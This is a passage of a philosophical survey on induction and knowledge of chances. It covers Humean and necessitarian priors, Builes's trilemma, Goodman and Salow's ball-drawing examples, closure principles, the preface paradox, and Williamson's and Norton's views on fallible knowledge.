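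*Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* uses explanation to argue that Humeans should not learn from samples at all. The argument concerns the principle of indifference, which gives different results depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that could hold red, blue and green marbles, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Although the lamp has two possible states, the probability that it is on is 1/3, not 1/2, because the draw explains the state of the lamp. The paper proposes always spreading our credence evenly over the possibilities that explain the others.

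If chances govern events, a coin's chance of landing heads explains its flips. So we should spread our credence evenly over the possible values of that chance, which leads to Laplace's rule of succession. If Humeans are right, particular events explain the chances, so we should spread our credence evenly over sequences of flips, and we can then learn nothing about unobserved flips from any sample. This would supply what Bhogal's argument lacked.

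A Humean can answer that nothing in Humeanism requires such an opinionated prior. The calculation for governing chances also assumes that one chance covers all the flips. If each flip might have its own chance, and we spread our credence evenly and separately over each one, the probability that the next flip lands heads is always 1/2. Beebee's question therefore applies to chances too.

### Builes's challenge to both sides

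Builes, in *The Ineffability of Induction*, argues that both Humeans and ordinary necessitarians can make sense of physics only with an extreme bias. He sets out three claims that seem modest but can't all be true:

1. If two complete possible histories of the world both fit our evidence, it is reasonable not to be certain of one over the other.
2. If physicists had overwhelming evidence for a simple deterministic law, it would be wrong to give that law a probability of 0.
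3. However the world has gone so far, it could go on in more ways than anyone could list, even in an endless list. An apple might fall at any rate at all between 0 and 10 metres per second squared, for example.

The proof starts from the fact that at most nine mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability above 1/10, at most 99 can each have one above 1/100, and so on. So we could put all the possibilities with a probability above 0 in a list, though the list might be infinite. Suppose we know exactly how the world began. The deterministic law then allows only one history. If that history has a probability above 0, then for someone who reasons as claim 1 allows, every rival history must have one too. But there are too many rivals for even an infinite list. So this person has to give the law a probability of 0, which contradicts claim 2.

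The proof is correct, but claim 1 is much stronger than it looks. Haldane's prior for the primrose violates the corresponding claim about chances, since it gave some probability to the whole range of chances below 1/2 but none to any single value. If he had supposed that the chance was either exactly 1/2 or exactly 0.4, he would have had to be certain it was 1/2. But he was not dogmatic, since 400 seedlings were enough to change the verdict. A physicist can likewise give zero probability to each way the world might go wrong and a reasonable amount to all of them together.

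Builes supports claim 1 with a story in which God shows us two books that agree about the past and tells us that one describes the actual world. In one book the world stays regular, and in the other it becomes irregular. It seems wrong to be certain of the regular one, but how confident we should be depends on how God chose the books. Suppose we began with a probability of 1/2 for the regular world and spread the rest over the irregular ones. If God pairs the regular world with an irregular one drawn at random from the same spread, and always pairs an irregular world with the regular one, then the two books are equally probable. We can therefore be uncertain in the story without accepting claim 1.

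Builes himself would reject claim 3. He suggests that matter may have an inner nature that we cannot conceive and that might make irregular worlds impossible. To show how this could help, he imagines that every possible world is a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares, whose columns represent successive times. In each of the first five columns, the top two squares are black and the rest are white. The table gives the probability that the other five columns are the same as the first five, for people with different starting points.

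| Starting point | Probability that the pattern continues |
|---|---|
| All 2<sup>100</sup> grids are equally probable | 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> |
| As above, with an equally probable law-governed version of each unchanging grid | about 2 in 2<sup>50</sup> |
| A probability of one in a million that only unchanging grids are possible | 0.999999 |
| As above, with another one in a million that grids must be unchanging for the first five columns only | 0.5 |

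The third figure is impressive and correct. There are only 2<sup>10</sup> unchanging grids, so each gets far more probability than any of the 2<sup>100</sup> others. Even after three columns, the pattern is slightly more likely than not to continue.

But a necessitarian can get the same figure by first giving a probability of one in a million to there being a law that keeps the columns the same, then dividing that probability among the 2<sup>10</sup> patterns. Builes's figure for necessitarians is low because he counts each law-governed grid as one more equally probable world. A Humean can also give one in a million to the unchanging grids without mentioning laws. The result comes from setting aside some probability for regularity in advance, as Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed.

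Builes recognises that the last row of the table is the grue problem. He answers that a necessity that stopped after five columns would be arbitrary, and that there are good arguments against arbitrary necessities. There may be such arguments, but Foster said much the same about laws that lapse.

### What explanation adds to a preference for simple laws

Chen thinks that Humeans and necessitarians both need a principle that simpler laws are more probable. He compares the law that force equals mass times acceleration with a law that agrees with it until some future time and then follows a complicated formula. Our evidence fits both. He argues that the uniformity principle would not exclude the second law, because we can write it as a single rule for all times. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Chen accepts that we cannot ultimately justify a preference for simple laws,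 but argues that we must adopt some basic principle to explain why induction works.

Someone who starts with this preference can learn from samples by conditioning, so it is not obvious what explanation adds. Conditioning already favors laws that make the sample probable, and giving a law a further bonus for explaining the sample well would violate the Bayesian rule. Explanation is more useful before the data come in, as a reason to take seriously the hypothesis that a single law or a single chance covers all the cases, instead of starting with every sequence equally probable. The marble and lamp examples support this well.

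A law can explain the regularity observed so far without continuing to hold, so a necessitarian must rely on simplicity to exclude laws that stop holding. A Humean who thinks that simple mosaics are more probable will make the same predictions from the same observations of emeralds. Necessitarians can add that a law makes the emeralds green, but on Chen's view neither they nor Humeans can give a deeper reason for expecting the world to be simple.

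## How much can be known about a chance, and at what risk of error

Someone who starts with a preference for simple hypotheses can become nearly certain of one after enough observations. But no sample can make them completely certain of a chance between 0 and 1, because other chances could have produced the same data. So whether anyone can know a chance depends on whether people can know something when their evidence leaves some probability that it is false. Philosophers disagree about this even when they agree about the calculations.

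### Just enough evidence

In Goodman and Salow's example Bias Detection, a person draws balls from a bag of ten, putting each one back before drawing again. Either five or six of the balls are red and the rest are black, so the chance of drawing red is either 0.5 or 0.6. In fact six are red.

A red ball is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times as probable if the bag has six red balls as it is if there are five, and a black ball is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. So each red draw multiplies the odds that there are six red balls by 1.2, and each black draw multiplies them by 0.8. Suppose that the odds are even at the start, and that the person needs odds of 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99, to believe that there are six. Each draw adds, on average,

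0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

to the logarithm of the odds. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.595, so it takes about 228 draws to reach 99 to 1 at this rate.

After 230 draws, the odds favour the right bag by at least 99 to 1 only about half the time, and about 6 per cent of the time they favour the wrong bag. The person needs about 640 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of odds that high for the right bag.

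Suppose that 137 of the first 229 balls are red. The next few draws might go like this:

| Draw | Colour | Odds that there are six red balls | At least 99 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | red | 85.5 to 1 | no |
| 230 | red | 102.6 to 1 | yes |
| 231 | black | 82.1 to 1 | no |
| 232 | red | 98.5 to 1 | no |
| 233 | red | 118.2 to 1 | yes |

The black ball on draw 231 takes the belief away, and the next red one does not quite restore it.

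On Goodman and Salow's theory, people can rule out situations that are sufficiently abnormal, and the size of such changes depends on the question being asked. If the question is which bag it is, all the situations in which the bag has six red balls are equally normal, however the later draws go. The person then cannot rule out that the next 42 balls will all be black, and if they are, the odds will be more than 99 to 1 for the other bag. So an observation compatible with everything the person believed can reverse their opinion. A finer question lets the person believe that 20 draws in a row won't all be black. But if they know how many draws there will be and the question covers the colour of each one, all the sequences from the bag with five of each colour are equally normal, which may leave them with no useful beliefs about the draws.

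### Should someone who knows stop looking?

If one draw can take knowledge away, perhaps a person who has that knowledge should not make the draw. Carter and Hawthorne's *Dogmatism & Inquiry* discusses this puzzle using a bag of three balls, at least one red and at least one black. In fact two are red. Each red draw doubles the odds that two are red, and each black draw halves them, so after 14 red and 7 black the odds are 128 to 1.

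Suppose that this is enough for knowledge, and that the person cares only about how many red balls there are. The next ball has a 1 in 3 chance of being black, which would cut the odds to 64 to 1 and might destroy the knowledge. If the aim of an enquiry is to know the answer, the person has already achieved it and should refuse to draw again, since another draw can only do harm. The same reasoning implies that Stella, who has read in a timetable that her train leaves from platform 2, must not look at the departures board, since it might be wrong and mislead her. Carter and Hawthorne find this hard to accept.

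They reply that someone who aims to meet the standards for belief will want to know that they know the answer. More draws of the same kind can provide this further knowledge, so the person still has a reason to make them. This reply isn't available to anyone who thinks that people who know something are always in a position to know that they know it. It also seems to misdescribe Stella, who looks at the board because she cares about the platform, not about her state of knowledge.

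It may help that the loss is usually temporary. With seven more reds than blacks, the chance that the lead will ever disappear is (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or 1 in 128. A person who keeps drawing will almost certainly reach odds far above 128 to 1 and stay there.

The puzzle does not arise for someone who cares only about probabilities. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who condition on free evidence can never expect it to make their decisions worse. Carter and Hawthorne consider replies of this sort, in which the person draws again to gain confidence or accuracy, but they want to preserve the idea that enquiry aims only at knowledge.

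### Knowing a chance within bounds

Both bags allow only two chances. If a coin's chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, no number of flips will single out one value, and we can learn at most that the chance lies between certain limits.

Bjorn learns about his weight in the same way when his scale reads 175.4 pounds. Goodman and Salow explain that the reading leaves open an unbroken range of weights that includes both his real weight and 175.4 pounds.

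Bjorn can narrow the range by using a second scale. Suppose that after one reading he believes his weight is within a pound of it. After two, he should believe it is within about 0.71 pounds (1/√2) of their average, because the average of two independent readings varies less than either. If the first scale reads 175.4 and the second reads 176.4, his range changes from 174.4–176.4 to about 175.2–176.6. The new range is narrower, but he no longer believes that he weighs at most 176.4 pounds. Goodman and Salow calculate that if the ranges he believes have a probability of about 0.95, more than a third of second readings will make him give up one of his earlier limits.

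The method also works for coins. Suppose someone starts with an even spread of credence over all possible chances, sees 600 heads in 1,000 flips, and has a threshold of 0.95. They should believe that the chance of heads is between about 0.57 and 0.63. If the chance is in fact 0.6, they know that it is in this range. Goodman and Salow point out that statisticians' ordinary use of confidence intervals can correspond to knowledge in favourable cases.

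Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many flips, and the same is true of the margin in Hoeffding's bound. But the range from 0.57 to 0.63 has a 5 per cent probability of not containing the chance, and only the full range from 0 to 1 has no risk. So anyone who says that people can know something informative about a coin's chance must accept that they can know it at some risk of error.

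### Many small risks

Even a 1 per cent risk of error can matter, because risks can add up when a person deduces something from several things they know. *Multi-premise closure* allows such deductions, however many things the person combines, and the arguments about flukes and lotteries use it. *Single-premise closure*, as *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* states it, concerns what someone deduces from one thing they know. These deductions never increase the risk, because a conclusion is at least as probable as a premise that entails it.

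The preface paradox, which D. C. Makinson described in 1965, illustrates the problem. Suppose a historian writes a book of 300 claims, each checked carefully enough to have a probability of 0.99. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.05. Historians often apologise in the preface for the errors that no doubt remain. But if the historian knows each claim, multi-premise closure implies that they are in a position to know that the book has no errors.

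In an example by Goodman and Salow, ten people each flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a probability threshold of 0.99, an onlooker thinking about just one of them can know that this person will need at most seven flips, which has a probability of about 0.992. The probability that all ten will need at most seven is about 0.92, below the threshold. With 89 people, the probability is less than half.

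So three attractive claims conflict: that we can know things that have some probability of being false, that we can know only what is highly probable, and that we can always know the conjunction of things we know.

### What to give up

The simplest solution is to give up multi-premise closure. Rothschild and Spectre argue that many philosophers are already committed to a threshold, because they think knowledge requires rational belief and rational belief requires a high enough credence. A threshold lets a person know each of two claims without knowing that both are true, just as it lets them know that one of two claims is true without knowing which.

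But the resulting knowledge can be odd. Suppose again that a woman flips a row of 1,000 coins in order until one lands heads. If an onlooker knows that coin 30 won't land tails, he knows that either she won't flip it or it will land heads. If he then learns that she has flipped it, he should stop believing this "either-or" claim rather than conclude that the coin landed heads. John Hawthorne calls this sort of knowledge "junk".

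Things are worse if high probability is enough for rational belief, a view Richard Foley called the Lockean thesis. With a threshold of 0.99, someone watching a single coin-flipper should believe that there will be at most seven flips, and that there won't be exactly seven, but not that there will be at most six, even though this follows from the first two beliefs. Similarly, Bjorn should believe of every exact weight that it isn't his.

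*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies the probability thresholds at which Lockean beliefs are deductively closed. Raising the threshold can make closure fail. Suppose that there are three possibilities with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.9, the person's beliefs are closed, because they all follow from the first possibility, which is itself probable enough to believe. With a threshold of 0.96, the person should believe that the second possibility is false and that the third is false, but not that both are false.

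Goodman and Salow keep both closure and the threshold by making knowledge depend on the question. The table shows what someone should believe about the ten coin-flippers on two questions.

| Question | Threshold | Total number of tails | Most flips anyone will need |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tails will there be in all? | 0.75 | 5 to 14 | 15 |
| | 0.95 | 2 to 18 | 19 |
| How long will it take until every coin has landed heads? | 0.75 | 2 to 50 | 6 |
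| | 0.95 | 1 to 70 | 8 |

A person asking about time can't rule out that all ten people will need eight flips, which would give 70 tails. A person asking about the number of tails can rule that out, but can't rule out that one person will get all 18 tails and need 19 flips. Closure holds for each question, but a person may not be able to combine an answer to one with an answer to the other.

This is awkward for someone who wants to use both results at once, but it seems right about science. Physicists rely on hundreds of measurements, each with its own margin of error, and would not claim to know that they are all correct. Among 100 results that each have a 95 per cent probability of being correct, we should expect about five to be wrong.

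Timothy Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, instead rejects the idea that we can know only what is probable. On this view, a belief is safe if it is true in every situation close to the actual one, and the number of small risks doesn't matter. If the first flipper needs no more than seven flips in any close situation, and the same is true of each of the other 88, then there is no close situation in which any of them needs more. So an onlooker could know that all 89 will finish within seven flips, even though this will probably not happen.

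Schulz (2021) notes in *One or Two Puzzles about Knowledge Probability and Conditionals* that if our credences should match the probabilities on our evidence, it seems that we can't rationally give a probability of 1/2 or less to something we know. Williamson can reply that whatever we know is part of our evidence, so its probability on that evidence is 1 even if its objective chance is low. But then the onlooker should apparently bet at any odds that all 89 will finish in time, which would be reckless.

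Williamson (2014) also describes how someone can know something even though it is almost certain on their evidence that they don't know it. Williamson suggests that people who overlook this possibility will find scepticism and failures of closure more plausible than they should. The warning is fair, since "you probably don't know" does not entail "you don't know", but the possibility does not make the bet any more attractive.

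### High probability and nothing more

One could avoid all these choices by saying that the evidence makes some claims about chances very probable but that nobody knows any of them. The draws from the bag strongly support this view. The evidence doesn't change in any special way between odds of 85 to 1 and 103 to 1, and once we know the odds, we know everything the draws show about the bag. Adding that someone gained knowledge on draw 230, lost it on draw 231 and regained it on draw 233 doesn't help anyone predict the next ball or decide how much to bet on it. The probability-only view also has no trouble with the preface, since 300 claims can each be very probable even though they are probably not all true.

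It can also explain why claims to fallible knowledge sound strange. In 1996, David Lewis thought it sounds wrong to say that somebody knows something but has not eliminated every possible source of error. He argued that we still have ordinary knowledge because we may properly ignore some possibilities, and he listed rules for which ones. Norton (2025), in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*, regards such rules as an elaborate inductive logic, as fallible as any other.

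Norton himself argues that we can never be completely assured of a truth that could have been otherwise, because we can learn such truths only through inductive support from experience, and inductive support always leaves open the possibility that a claim is false. But Norton thinks the support for established science is strong enough to treat as settling the matter for all practical purposes, so Norton is not a sceptic about induction.

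According to Norton, this leaves three options for defining knowledge. We can require something beyond strong inductive support, require only that support, or stop looking for a precise definition. Philosophers usually also require that the belief be true, but we can find out whether a well-supported claim is true only by getting more support for it. Norton calls this the *opacity of truth* and illustrates it with a fable. A ruler builds a Library of Truth and orders the guard to admit only works whose truth is assured. A year later its shelves are empty, while a secret library of well-justified works has filled up quickly.

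Norton would accept either of the other two options, and thinks that inductive support should replace knowledge as the central concept. He cites others who have taken similar positions. Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1968 that belief should take over the role that philosophers had given to knowledge. Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that once people are satisfied that a belief rests on good evidence, they learn nothing more by asking whether they know it. David Papineau, whose earlier defence of reliabilism gave knowledge an important role, argued in 2021 that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence.

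The fable is less convincing than it looks, because the guard demands proof. A guard who admitted works on strong evidence would fill the Library of Truth with the same books as the other library, including the same mistakes. The difference would appear when a book turned out to be false. The librarian at the Library of Truth would say it had never belonged there, while the other librarian would say it had belonged until the evidence changed. People who find out they were wrong usually talk like the librarian at the Library of Truth, saying they thought they knew rather than that they used to know.

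The view that strong support is enough for knowledge also has a strange result for lotteries. Norton says that we have strong support for the claim that any given ticket will lose. On this view, a person can therefore know of every ticket that it will lose, including the one that is about to win. So it is better to do without a precise concept of knowledge.

Some consequences of that option are easy to accept. Carter and Hawthorne hold that we should believe only what we know, and stop enquiring into a question only when we know the answer. If nobody can know how many red balls are in the bag, these rules imply that nobody should ever believe an answer or stop drawing. But we can replace the rules, for example with one that lets us stop when another draw is no longer worth the trouble. The option also implies that a pollster doesn't know who will win an election, even after asking a large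 share of the voters and finding that 90 per cent support one candidate. That sounds wrong, but the pollster can still report how probable the result is.

The view that any probability of error prevents knowledge is hard to limit to conclusions drawn from samples. The person's probability that there are six red balls depends on having seen 138 red balls in 230 draws. They may have miscounted, or misremembered what they were told about the bag, so on this view they do not know these things either. They can still reason without known starting points, using Jeffrey's rule for revising credences when the evidence itself is uncertain. But denying that they know their evidence goes well beyond doubts about induction, because it means giving up nearly everything people ordinarily claim to know about the world, including what they have just seen. Someone unwilling to do that has to allow some risk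 of error in what they know about the draws, and then needs another reason to deny that they can know what is in the bag.
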